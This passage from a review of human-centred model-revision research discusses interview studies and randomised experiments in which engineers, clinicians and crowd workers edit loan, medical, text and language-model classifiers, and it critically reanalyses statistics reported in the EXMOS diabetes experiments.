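The researchers' suggested edits included raising the score for low debt, so the two participants who flattened the curve were following a suggestion. It is hard to know whether they would have flattened it unprompted. The other two decisions in the table are better evidence of what participants wanted, because they went against the suggestion.

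The edits also resembled what participants did at work. Both people who flattened the rise had to remove odd patterns from their own models because lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and it would be hard to justify refusing someone partly for owing too little. The person who smoothed the curve was the one with the automatic smoothing software. The person who wanted to consult finance experts was the only one of the five who worked outside finance. With so few participants, these matches could be coincidence, but it seems likely that professional habit influenced the edits.

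Participants applied at least four standards: fit to the data, knowledge of the field, fairness to applicants, and whether the lender could explain the result. If the rise at low debt is real, keeping it fits the data better. In the invented example, the first applicant's chance of repaying would still be 77%, and the edited model would overstate it by six points. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, and some borrowers would take on debt they could not repay. Flattening the rise would be fairer, as one participant understood fairness, and would help the lender meet its duty to explain refusals. Knowledge of the field may explain why the rise exists, but it is not enough to decide whether a lender should act on it.

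The argument about open accounts has a technical problem, because a manual edit to the debt curve leaves the curve for open accounts unchanged, and whatever the debt curve contributed is lost. If someone instead retrained the model with the debt curve held flat, the curve for open accounts could change to capture more of the effect of inexperience. This is a good reason to prefer retraining when the aim is to remove one feature's influence without losing the information behind it.

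### Whose standard counts

In a company, these standards often belong to different people. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and sorted the people involved into three roles. Builders develop the model, "breakers" check it against their knowledge of the field, the business or the law, and consumers use its output. At one bank that lends to businesses, staff who deal with clients had to justify refusals and also wanted explanations that showed how to turn a refusal into an approval. At another, builders had to convince a risk officer that a proposed model would not be biased. Seventeen of the 22 practitioners were data scientists or machine learning engineers, so the study mostly describes other people's standards as builders see them.

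One interviewee had found that users often expect a change in an input to move the prediction in a particular direction, such as that a higher grade average or test score should never hurt an applicant. Her team could enforce such a rule while training the model and then guarantee to users that it held, which helped them trust the model. GAM Changer has a tool for the same purpose, which makes a curve only rise or only fall. All seven data scientists gave this tool the highest rating.

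Another interviewee warned that clients also have "superstitions", beliefs about their data that turn out to be folk wisdom. Accuracy is a partial check on such beliefs. If enforcing one makes a model much less accurate, either the belief is wrong or something else needs investigating. The interviewee who used directional rules said she lacked good tools for finding out which. The check also fails when a belief concerns very few people, as happened with the pneumonia model.

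### Physicians and the pneumonia model

GAM Changer describes editing medical models with two physicians who were on the research team. A machine learning researcher edited the pneumonia model during a video call with a physician and two other researchers. The model's predicted risk of death dropped sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. Wang and colleagues found the same drop in the two models built from decision trees, where it was harder to see.

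Few patients were this old, so a handful of unusual cases could have caused the drop. People who live past 100 may also be unusually resilient. The physicians worried that the model would deny care to very old patients without good evidence that they needed it less, so the team raised the predicted risk for these patients to match that of slightly younger ones.

The edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004, which is two of the 5,000 training patients the team measured it on. The tool's display shows the same loss in the affected age range, where the edited model wrongly predicted death for two more of the 28 patients. Accuracy within that group therefore fell by about seven percentage points. Even if the edit had turned all 28 predictions from right to wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.56 percentage points, so a tiny overall loss is weak evidence that an edit to a small group is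 sound.

The asthma case is more serious, because a dangerous pattern can make a model more accurate on past patients. The model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The researchers suspect that these patients had received earlier and more intensive care. If so, the prediction was right for patients treated that way but would be harmful if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit. The team set the contribution of asthma to zero, so the model treats asthma as carrying average risk. They called this edit conservative, since one could argue that the risk should be above average.

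The second physician edited a model that predicts whether children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physician considered false alarms safer than missed cases, so preferred high risk scores even for extreme blood pressure readings that were probably measurement errors. *Interpretability, Then What?* notes that the opposite preference would make sense in screening for prostate cancer, where false alarms do more harm.

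The choice of editing tool also involves judgement. Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 and contain 100, 300 and 100 patients. A physician thinks risk should never fall from one bin to the next. GAM Changer's monotonicity tool makes the smallest change that achieves this, weighted by the number of patients. It replaces the last two scores with their weighted average, $(300\times0.4+100\times0.2)/400=0.35$. Drawing a straight line from the first score to the last would give 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, which greatly lowers the score for the largest group. In the sepsis model, the team chose the monotonicity tool for children breathing faster than normal. A straight line would have removed a plateau that probably reflected common conditions such as asthma, which rarely call for sepsis treatment.

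The team planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow its performance there. Until someone does this, the edits show what two physicians considered safe, but not whether patients would benefit.

### Engineers who cannot redraw a curve

Before designing DeepFuse, Sun and colleagues interviewed five practitioners who build image classifiers in industry and use heatmaps to check them. The practitioners had three to eight years of experience with machine learning. All five gave strong reasons for using heatmaps, mainly that heatmaps helped them judge whether a model would cope with unfamiliar images, but they also described three difficulties.

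The first was the amount of work. One engineer wanted to see the heatmap for every image but usually checked only the misclassified ones, or only some of those. Another had a model with more than 4,000 classes and could examine only the main ones. An engineer who checks only mistakes will overlook faults behind correct predictions, as participants in the bird study often did.

They were also unsure whether a bad heatmap revealed a pattern that would cause more errors or was a one-off. One engineer compared arguing from selected heatmaps to cherry-picking, and another wanted a measure of how much the problem cases mattered across the whole dataset. Some of Hong and colleagues' interviewees had similar doubts about explanation tools for other kinds of models. One said the results of LIME, which explains individual predictions, changed a lot with the random seed.

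Finally, at least some engineers struggled to act on what they found. One had added training images to counter a type of failure, but the results were disappointing. Another found that completely unreasonable heatmaps often gave no clue about what to change. Sun and colleagues write that every participant found it challenging to change a model's behaviour, but their summary table lists this difficulty for only two of the five.

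The engineers agreed that a revision must not reduce accuracy, even when its purpose is to remove bias. One said that "accuracy is still the king" in industry, because a fairer model that failed more often would cost the client money. Another said they would care less about better attention if accuracy did not improve. But the same engineer thought that whether a model looked at the right part of an image mattered more than its score on a test set, since no test set covers every case. The two views are compatible if the engineer wants accuracy on future images and reasonable attention may be a useful sign of it.

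Some of the people Hong and colleagues interviewed had priorities other than accuracy. A physician working on a model of patient mortality cared most about preventing catastrophic errors, such as failing to treat someone in intensive care. A data scientist at a social media company had built a model mainly to learn why users came back. The physicians who edited the pneumonia model's age curve likewise accepted a small loss of accuracy to make the model safer.

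One of the five engineers said they would probably not use a new tool that took more effort than their current checks, and another did not want engineers to bear the expense of collecting human labels.

### Rules, features and sliders for language models

Language models also lack a separate curve for each feature. Recent tools instead let people work with concepts, such as "medical advice", or with patterns in the model's internal activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that interfaces to model internals have so far mainly served auditors and safety researchers.

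*Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) studied the most relevant participants, 12 Apple employees who worked on the safety of generative AI, most of them for less than a year. In one-hour sessions, they examined 400 language-model summaries of emails and text messages, many of them harmful or offensive. They then defined concepts in plain language and wrote if-then rules about them. A rule could block the summary, add a warning, or steer the model towards or away from a concept by changing its internal representations.

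Of the 24 rules participants wrote, ten blocked a summary, ten added a warning, four steered the model away from a concept, and none steered it towards one. These practitioners mostly chose to restrict or label the output rather than change the model's behaviour. The study does not establish why, but blocking and warning may be more familiar or better suited to dangerous content.

The rules reflect competing standards, much as the edits to the loan curve did. One participant wanted to warn about threats instead of blocking them, because someone who receives a threat needs to know about it. Another allowed mentions of death but suppressed graphic violence. Eight rules were meant to protect users' well-being with warnings, and four to keep the model from appearing biased or getting drawn into controversy. Participants wrote from their personal perspective, as Lam and colleagues had asked, so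 the rules may differ from what they would approve at work.

Eleven of the 12 participants found the tool helpful for writing rules, and several liked the clarity of the if-then format. That clarity may be partly misleading, because the tool uses a second language model to match cases to concepts. When a researcher checked ten of the participants' concepts, on average only 67% of the cases the model had matched to a concept fitted it. A rule that blocks a concept could therefore block a lot of harmless text. The study had no control group, and Lam and colleagues say it cannot support quantitative conclusions about whether the tool leads to better policies.

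*ConceptViz* (2025) presents a tool for exploring the features that a sparse autoencoder has found in a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, ideally with one meaning each. Users search for a concept, inspect the matching features, and strengthen or weaken one to see how the text changes. In one demonstration, a user found that a feature labelled as referring to plants also responded strongly to "plant" meaning a factory.

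Twelve computer science students who had taken part in research on language models tried the tool. They looked for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and then explored a topic of their choice. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, but the evaluation had no comparison group, and its results include no score for whether students chose the right feature. The students used steering to understand features, not to fix a model.

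A separate 2026 study with the same title as the 2025 work on image masks, *From Attribution to Action*, interviewed practitioners who first examined explanations and then gained controls for changing activations (steering). The researchers acknowledge that because steering always came second, practice and familiarity may have contributed to any change in how participants reasoned.

In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison, but with users of AI writing tools rather than engineers. Their tool generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways the model's activations vary between them, and turns these into sliders with labels such as "formality". Sixteen participants revised the same five drafts with sliders and with ordinary prompts. Half used the sliders first, and both interfaces ran on the same model.

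| Median rating (1 to 7) | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Success, as participants saw it | 6 | 6 |

Participants also worked faster with sliders, averaging 3.2 minutes per task compared with 5.7 without them. Fifteen of the 16 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. Steering therefore made revision easier, but it did not make participants feel more successful. Only 11 preferred it overall, a majority that could easily be due to chance.

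DimSteer's sliders change the model's activations while it generates text but not its parameters, so the effect ends when the user resets the sliders. They are also less precise than editing a curve in a GAM, which changes one known term in the sum. Participants were not convinced that a slider changed only what its label described, and their median rating on this question was 4.5 out of 7. Thirteen of them checked the changes by comparing versions of the text side by side.

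## Randomised experiments that measure accuracy after revision

Most of the people in these experiments were nurses, paramedics, students or online crowd workers, not engineers. They revised models with sliders, checkboxes or lists of words, and none of them could write a new loss function or choose a different type of model. The results therefore show which explanations help people with subject knowledge, or just common sense, to use a simple tool. Engineers might benefit less from the same explanations, because they would find some of the faults in a routine check of the data.

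Unlike in the studies of engineers, researchers in the best of these experiments randomly assigned participants to different versions of a tool, let everyone revise the same model, and compared the accuracy of the revised models. Other controlled experiments, such as the two in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), examined how explanations and feedback affect people's perceptions of a model.

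### Seventy healthcare workers and a diabetes model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked healthcare workers to improve a model that predicts whether a patient has diabetes. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used eight features, such as glucose level, body mass index and age, from the records of 768 women. Its test accuracy was 80%. The records had real faults, including outliers and many implausible zeros.

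The participants were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees with experience of caring for diabetes patients. All came through the health sciences faculty of the University of Maribor in Slovenia, and 63 of the 70 were under 30. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three dashboards:

- **Data-centred:** summary statistics, the distribution of each feature, and a score for the quality of the data.
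- **Model-centred:** the importance of each feature according to SHAP, and simple decision rules that approximate the model.
- **Combined:** all of the above.

Participants had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy by changing its training data. They could drop a feature or limit its range by hand, for instance to exclude patients over 80. They could also choose from a list of problems, such as outliers, for the software to correct. After each change, the software retrained the model and showed its new test accuracy.

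| | Data-centred | Model-centred | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 27 | 18 |
| Participants who raised accuracy, as reported | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
| Manual changes that beat the original accuracy | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automatic changes that beat it | 43% | 34% | 59% |

Final accuracy differed significantly between the groups on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of scores in several groups ($H=10.89$, $p=0.004$). Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the combined dashboard worked better than either of the others. However, the combined group also reported a significantly higher workload than each of the other groups on a standard questionnaire.

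The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, in how well they thought they understood the system, or in their scores on a test of understanding ($p$ was between 0.67 and 0.85). The researchers infer that the extra workload did not harm trust or understanding, but the groups were too small to support this. An experiment with 25 people in one group and 18 in the other has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.87 standard deviations, which is large, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

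### Two errors in the figures

The reported percentages don't fit the group sizes. No whole number of people out of 25 gives 59.25%, but 16 out of 27 does, to within rounding, and 10 out of 25 is exactly 40%. If the percentages and group sizes are correct, this would mean the labels are swapped and the model-centred group did better.

The other results make that very unlikely. In a technical report on the same experiment, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies*, put the data-centred group slightly ahead. The Mann–Whitney test agrees. Pairing each data-centred participant with each model-centred one makes $25\times27=675$ pairs, and the data-centred participant had the more accurate model in 426.5 of them, counting ties as half. If only 10 data-centred and 16 model-centred participants had improved the model, the highest possible count would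 be

$$10\times27+15\times11=435$$

A value as close to this as 426.5 would require almost everyone who improved the model in the first group to beat almost everyone who improved it in the second, and the same to be true of those who failed to improve it.

Now suppose instead that 16 of the 25 data-centred participants and 10 of the 27 model-centred ones improved the model, and that the remaining pairs split evenly. The expected count is then

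$$16\times17+\tfrac12(16\times10+9\times17)=428.5$$

which is almost exactly what the researchers found. They probably divided the right numbers of people by the wrong group sizes, in which case the true rates are 64% and 37%. The difference in final accuracy between these two groups was not statistically significant ($p=0.102$).

The second error affects the main conclusion. For the combined and data-centred groups, the paper reports $U=142.5$ and $p=0.004$. If the dashboards made no difference, $U$ would average $25\times18/2=225$, with a standard deviation of

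$$\sqrt{\frac{25\times18\times44}{12}}\approx40.6$$

The observed value is 2.03 standard deviations below the average, which gives a $p$ of about 0.04. The same calculation reproduces the paper's $p$-values for workload, so the reported 0.004 is probably a misprint. Bhattacharya and colleagues were making three comparisons, so they required $p$ to be below 0.0167. By that standard, the combined dashboard's lead was significant over the model-centred one ($p\approx0.002$) but not over the data-centred one.

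Dropouts could also have raised the combined group's success rate. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the survey or the task. They do not report how many people they originally assigned to each dashboard, but an even split would be about 31. If so, the combined group lost about 13 people, compared with six from the data-centred group and four from the model-centred group. The combined dashboard was the most demanding, so people who struggled with it may have given up. If every dropout is counted as a failure, the success rates would be 52% for the combined group (16 of 31), 52% for the data-centred group and 32% for the model-centred group.

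### Choosing the best model by its displayed accuracy

The software showed participants the test accuracy after every change, and the researchers told them to switch to the version with the highest accuracy before finishing. Selecting a version this way inflates the measured gains, because some changes raise accuracy on a particular set of test patients by luck.

Suppose a change to the training data has no real benefit but flips ten test predictions, each as likely to become right as to become wrong. Displayed accuracy rises if at least six become right, which has a probability of 38%. If someone tries five such changes, and their effects are independent, the chance that at least one appears to help is

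$$1-0.62^5\approx91\%$$

The share of participants in the combined group who raised accuracy is weak evidence that their models would do better on new patients. Some of the real changes were surely useful, since removing impossible values should help a model. The researchers could have measured performance on new patients by scoring the final models on a second set of patients whose results the participants never saw.

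Luck of this kind affects all three groups, so it would not create a difference between them unless one group tried more changes. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not report the number of attempts per group, but the combined group averaged 17 clicks while editing by hand, compared with 26 for the data-centred group and 19 for the model-centred group, so there is no sign that it searched harder. A larger share of the combined group's individual changes also beat the original accuracy. This share is a rough guide, because people often build on their last change, so one lucky change can make several later ones look successful.

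The experiment had no group without explanations. Bhattacharya and colleagues defend this by citing earlier findings that participants respond positively only when they see explanations. That might justify leaving out such a group when measuring opinions, but not when measuring accuracy. Every participant could see the accuracy after each change, so someone without explanations could have raised it by trial and error. The experiment can therefore compare the dashboards with each other, but it can't show how much any of them helped.

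### Why feature importance was hard to act on

Bhattacharya and colleagues also interviewed 30 other healthcare workers from the same faculty, ten for each dashboard. Sixteen of the 30 said that model-centred explanations alone were insufficient or gave them nothing to act on, although only 20 had a dashboard that included such explanations.

One reason was that participants already had views about which features matter. One interviewee said that glucose is the most important sign of diabetes, and that some specialists might consider insulin important but nurses do not. Such a person learns nothing new from a chart that ranks glucose first, and may just think a chart that ranks insulin highly is wrong. Neither chart suggests a change to the training data, whereas one showing that many patients have a value of zero suggests raising the lower limit. One interviewee said that seeing so many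 zeros made them suspect a fault in the system rather than something unusual about the patients.

Feature importance also did little to explain the effect of a change. One person noticed that accuracy and the explanations had changed, with accuracy higher than before, but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". By contrast, 14 interviewees said data-centred explanations helped them understand the system after a change. Six of the ten people with the model-centred dashboard worried that incorrect changes would harm the predictions, and some suggested that nurses should make such decisions as a group.

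Another interviewee, a nurse, wanted to know which risk factors to target to lower a patient's risk. This is a different task from improving the model. SHAP shows how much the model uses a feature, but not how changing that feature would affect the patient's risk.

The data-centred dashboard also matched the available controls much better, because it described the training data and participants could revise the model only by changing that data. If they had been able to redraw a curve, as in GAM Changer, an explanation of the model would have suited the task better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that data-centred explanations are better for revising models in general. But it may understate their value for this task, because all three groups could see the distribution of each feature on the screen for manual changes.

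### Manual changes against automatic ones

In all three groups, manual changes succeeded more often than automatic ones. But participants chose which kind to make, so the difference could reflect who used each kind or when. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, compared the two kinds in a randomised experiment. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees online and assigned 37 to each kind of change. Everyone saw the same combined dashboard and had ten minutes to improve another diabetes model, also trained on records of female patients.

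| | Manual | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who raised accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Changes that beat the original accuracy | 71% | 51% |

The manual group ended with significantly more accurate models. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one making manual changes would have the more accurate model about 77% of the time. The manual group clicked more, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they retrained the model or in how their trust and understanding changed.

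Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the result to the control that manual changes give people with medical knowledge, but there are at least two other possible reasons. Participants were again trying to maximise an accuracy figure they could see. Sliders also offer an almost unlimited number of slightly different training sets, while a list of automatic corrections offers only a few. Someone using sliders is therefore more likely to find a version that happens to suit the test patients, even with the same number of attempts.

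Accuracy may also be an unfair measure of some automatic corrections. The dataset has many more patients without diabetes than with it, and one standard correction is to add artificial examples of the rarer group. This makes a model predict diabetes more often, which can catch more real cases but also cause more false alarms. Overall accuracy may then fall even if a clinic would prefer the new model.

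Some people in the manual group made the model worse and became sceptical of the process. One called direct changes to medical data too risky. The researchers recommend combining manual and automatic changes and having a group of experts approve them. Both groups saw the same explanations, so the experiment did not measure the effect of explanations.

### Three older experiments with text

Three earlier studies measured accuracy after non-engineers revised models that classify text: *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015), *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) and *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020). The models are simple by current standards, but the studies include a group without explanations and test data from a different source, both of which the diabetes experiments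 lack.

| | Participants | Random assignment | What the researchers compared | Test data from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulesza and colleagues | 77 people with little or no programming experience | Not stated | Explanations and word editing against labelling alone | No |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Crowd workers | Not stated | Two ways of choosing which documents to explain | Yes |
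| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues | Ten crowd workers per question | No separate groups | The same models before and after revision | Yes |

### Editing words or labelling messages

Kulesza and colleagues built an email sorter that put messages from online discussion groups into two folders, hockey and baseball, after learning from five examples of each. Participants had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible, with another 1,185 unlabelled messages to work on.

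The 37 people in the control group could only label messages. The other 40 could also see why the classifier had chosen a folder, and could add words, remove them or change their importance. The classifier was a naive Bayes model, which multiplies together the probabilities of the words in a message. The probability of word $w$ in folder $c$ is

$$\Pr(w\mid c)=\frac{p_{wc}+F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}$$

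where $F_{wc}$ is how often the word occurs in that folder's training messages and $p_{wc}$ is a small extra count, usually 1, that prevents probabilities of zero. When a user drags a word's bar higher, the tool raises $p_{wc}$, as if the word had occurred more often.

In an invented example, the classifier uses ten words, which together occur 20 times in each folder. "Stanley" occurs three times in hockey messages and never in baseball ones. Its probability is $4/30$ for hockey and $1/30$ for baseball, so each occurrence in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey over baseball by four. If a user raises the extra count for hockey from 1 to 7, the hockey probability becomes $10/36$ and the factor rises to 8.3. The edit also makes every other word a sixth less probable in hockey messages, because it increases the denominator.

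The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

| | Labels only | Explanations and word editing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, on average | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the words the tool used | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 with all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

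People with explanations did better while using the tool, and each of their actions improved F1 about twice as much as the control group's. But the tool limited the control group to ten automatically chosen words, while people with explanations could add their own and ended up with about 36 on average. When Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on all the words, the control group's classifiers performed better.

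This reversal doesn't show that word editing is worse than labelling, because the retrained classifiers ignored the participants' word edits and learned only from the messages they had labelled. The second comparison is therefore between 182 labels and 47. The researchers did not report on a classifier that used all the words and the edits together, which would probably be the best choice in practice. Their results do show that people who can edit words spend much less time labelling, which can reduce accuracy by more than the edits increase it.

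Participants who saw the explanations understood the classifier better, scoring 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how it worked, compared with 10.4 for the control group. But higher scores were only weakly related to better classifiers (rank correlation 0.28). The experiment also can't separate the effect of seeing explanations from the effect of being able to edit words, because the same people got both. A third group that could edit words without seeing explanations would have helped separate the two.

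### Removing words that do not belong

Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that labelled messages as being about Christianity or atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on test messages from the same discussion groups, partly because it used authors' names and information from message headers. On a new collection of 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing.

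Crowd workers then removed words they thought were irrelevant. Each saw ten messages, along with the ten words that mattered most to each prediction according to LIME, the method for explaining individual predictions. In the first round, ten people each marked words for deletion, which produced ten retrained classifiers. Five new people per classifier then each made their own revision, which produced 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. The workers did not know that the web pages existed, so they could not tailor their deletions to those pages.

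Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds. Getting from the original classifier to each final one took just under 11 minutes of work. The 250 final classifiers are much weaker evidence than 250 independent revisions would be, because they all build on the choices of the first ten people. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who removed words without explanations, for example from a list of the most common words in each class.

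The experiment compared choosing the ten messages at random with choosing them by the words in their explanations. The second method gives each word an importance based on its weight across all explanations, then repeatedly picks the message whose explanation adds the most importance not yet covered. Suppose the importances are 4 for "posting", 3 for "host", 2 for "god" and 1 for "Keith". The method first picks a message explained by "posting" and "host", which adds 7. A message with "posting" and "god" would then add only 2, so the method next picks one with "god" and "Keith", which adds 3. People who saw messages chosen by the second method removed more words (200 on average, against 157 with random selection) and produced more accurate classifiers.

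Ribeiro and colleagues also made a cleaned version of the classifier by removing many of the misleading words themselves. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues later used the same two subjects and the same collection of web pages, with a neural network and crowd workers. In both cases, revision lowered the score on messages from the original source and raised it on the web pages:

| | Discussion groups | Web pages |
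|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, original (accuracy) | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, cleaned by the researchers | 88.6% | 69.0% |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, original (average F1) | 0.853 | 0.731 |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, revised by crowd workers | 0.828 | 0.799 |

The leaf classifier showed the same pattern when its background changed. This makes the choice of which score to display in the diabetes experiments more worrying. If the crowd workers had seen accuracy on the discussion groups and tried to maximise it, they would have had a reason to put the misleading words back.

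### Switching off parts of a neural network

The neural networks in the study by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had 30 internal features that each responded to certain short phrases. For each feature, the researchers showed ten crowd workers a word cloud of these phrases and asked which class it suggested. If the majority did not choose the class that the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off by setting its weights to zero. They then retrained the remaining weights in the final layer on the original data. No individual participant revised a model. Each result is an average over three networks trained from different random starting points.

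In the religion task, the researchers switched off about 14 of the 30 features based on the workers' answers. Many of the words most strongly linked to atheism were names of people who had posted in the discussion groups, and those names are useless on other websites. The gains were much smaller when the original data had no obvious flaw like this. For a network trained to judge whether clothing reviews were positive, switching off six features lowered F1 on other clothing reviews from 0.862 to 0.856 and raised it on music reviews from 0.695 to 0.701.

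In one experiment, the researchers checked whether the workers' judgement mattered. They took a network that classified restaurant reviews, ranked its features by how well the workers' answers matched the network's use of them, and switched off ten at a time. Switching off the lowest-ranked ten raised F1 from 0.732 to 0.743, but switching off the middle ten lowered it to 0.710 and switching off the highest ten lowered it to 0.676. The improvement therefore depended on which features were switched off. In a similar test on product categories, however, switching off the lowest ten slightly reduced F1, from 0.829 to 0.821.

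The ratings were less useful for an LSTM, a second type of network that reads text as a sequence. Removing the ten features rated in the middle harmed the model more than removing the ten rated highest. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that the word clouds did not accurately show what these features did. People can give sensible answers about an explanation and still make a model worse if the explanation is wrong.

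Crowd workers also had mixed success in reducing gender bias. The researchers measured bias by taking the gap between the overall error rate and the rate for texts mentioning men, and adding the same gap for texts mentioning women. In a network that distinguished surgeons from nurses, the workers' feedback reduced this measure from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives, while F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.934. But in a network that detected abusive posts, the false-positive measure rose from 0.232 to 0.303.

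Many of the features that the workers kept in the second network responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The workers were right that such phrases indicate abuse, but keeping the features left the network with a link between women and abuse. The researchers then had one person switch off every feature involving gendered words, even if it also detected abuse. This reduced the false-positive measure to 0.205, but F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.743. Someone had to decide how much accuracy to give up for less bias on each feature that mixed the two, but the crowd workers were asked only which class a word cloud suggested.

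## Whether participants' impressions match what happened to the model

In the EXMOS experiment with healthcare workers, trust was about the same with all three dashboards, although the accuracy of the revised models differed. Many studies of model revision report participants' opinions as a sign of success because opinions are easier to collect than a second test set. This works only if people's opinion of a model rises when the model gets better and otherwise stays the same.

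### Four judgements in one questionnaire

Questionnaires often mix four judgements that need different kinds of evidence:

| Judgement | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate | "The model is able to distinguish between hockey and baseball emails" | Test the model on new data |
| Its reasons are sound | The heatmap covers the person and nothing irrelevant | Change the evidence and see whether the output changes |
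| The explanation is satisfying | "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations" | No check is possible, because people are describing their own reaction |
| The tool is useful | The tool helps to improve a model | Compare what people achieve with and without it |

The raters who scored attention in the GRADIA study made only the second judgement, and respondents to the DeepFuse survey made only the fourth. Trust scores are harder to classify. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, averaged people's agreement with three statements: that the system is reliable, that its outputs are as good as a highly competent person's, and that it is easy to follow. The first two are about accuracy and the third is about understanding, so a change in the average could come from either.

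Revision can also move the first two judgements in opposite directions, as it did for the leaf classifier on its original test images.

### Explanations with no new information

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but adds nothing to what the reader already knows. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information that people can use in later cases. Participants chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming their Social Security pension to receive the most money in total.

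The researchers divided 189 online participants equally into three groups. Very few considered themselves experts on the subject. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each one. When the best age to claim was 70, the placebic group read that claiming then brings the most benefits in the long run. The actionable group read that the person has a long lifespan and should therefore claim later, for higher monthly payments. The third group read no explanation. All three groups then took a test of ten more scenarios without explanations.

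The average test error was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The three groups differed significantly ($F(2,186)=5.89$, $p=0.003$), and so did the actionable and placebic groups ($p=0.0025$). Actionable explanations did not significantly reduce the error compared with no explanation ($p=0.073$), but they did significantly increase the bonus participants earned for accurate answers ($p=0.036$).

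After the test, participants rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Placebic against actionable | Correlation with the person's own test error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the practice section | $p=0.45$ | −0.39 |
| Satisfaction with the agent that gave the explanations | $p=0.84$ | −0.07 |
| How much the explanations helped | $p=0.09$ | −0.32 |

None of the three ratings differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Shymanski and colleagues write in their abstract that people found the two equally satisfying, but they showed equivalence for only one rating, satisfaction with the agent (to within half a point, $p=0.048$). With 63 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Actionable explanations reduced test error by about 0.6 standard deviations and raised the helpfulness rating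 by 0.3, so that rating may be a less sensitive measure of the same benefit.

Participants who made smaller errors did give higher ratings on two of the items. But participants had seen their error and bonus after every test answer, so they may have been rating their own score. The same could easily have happened in the DeepFuse study, where participants saw their model's results before rating the tool.

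In an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried to show that almost any explanation satisfies people more than none. The Social Security experiment did not support this, since placebic (empty) explanations were no more satisfying than no explanation ($p=0.61$). The ratings were unresponsive to explanations of any kind, not just empty ones.

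Scores on a standard questionnaire about explanation quality can be just as insensitive to what participants saw. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 104 people, mostly university staff and students, after they had played blackjack with advice from a model. People who used the accurate model without explanations gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, while the highest average in any group that saw explanations was 0.78. Each group had only about 13 people, but the scores should still have differed more than this, since one group had no explanations to rate.

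### Confidence in identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, studied a task closer to debugging. They trained four programs, called agents, to play the video game Ms. Pacman using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Each agent had a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible.

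The researchers recruited 100 people online. Each person saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each, choosing the agent's goal from the list and rating their confidence. Guessing would get 25% of the answers right. Participants then rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident or very confident | Correct otherwise | Rated ease | Rated understanding |
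|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53% | 57% | 46% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Chart and description of expected rewards | 35% | 37% | 34% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 29% | 28% | 30% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 23% | 24% | 22% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

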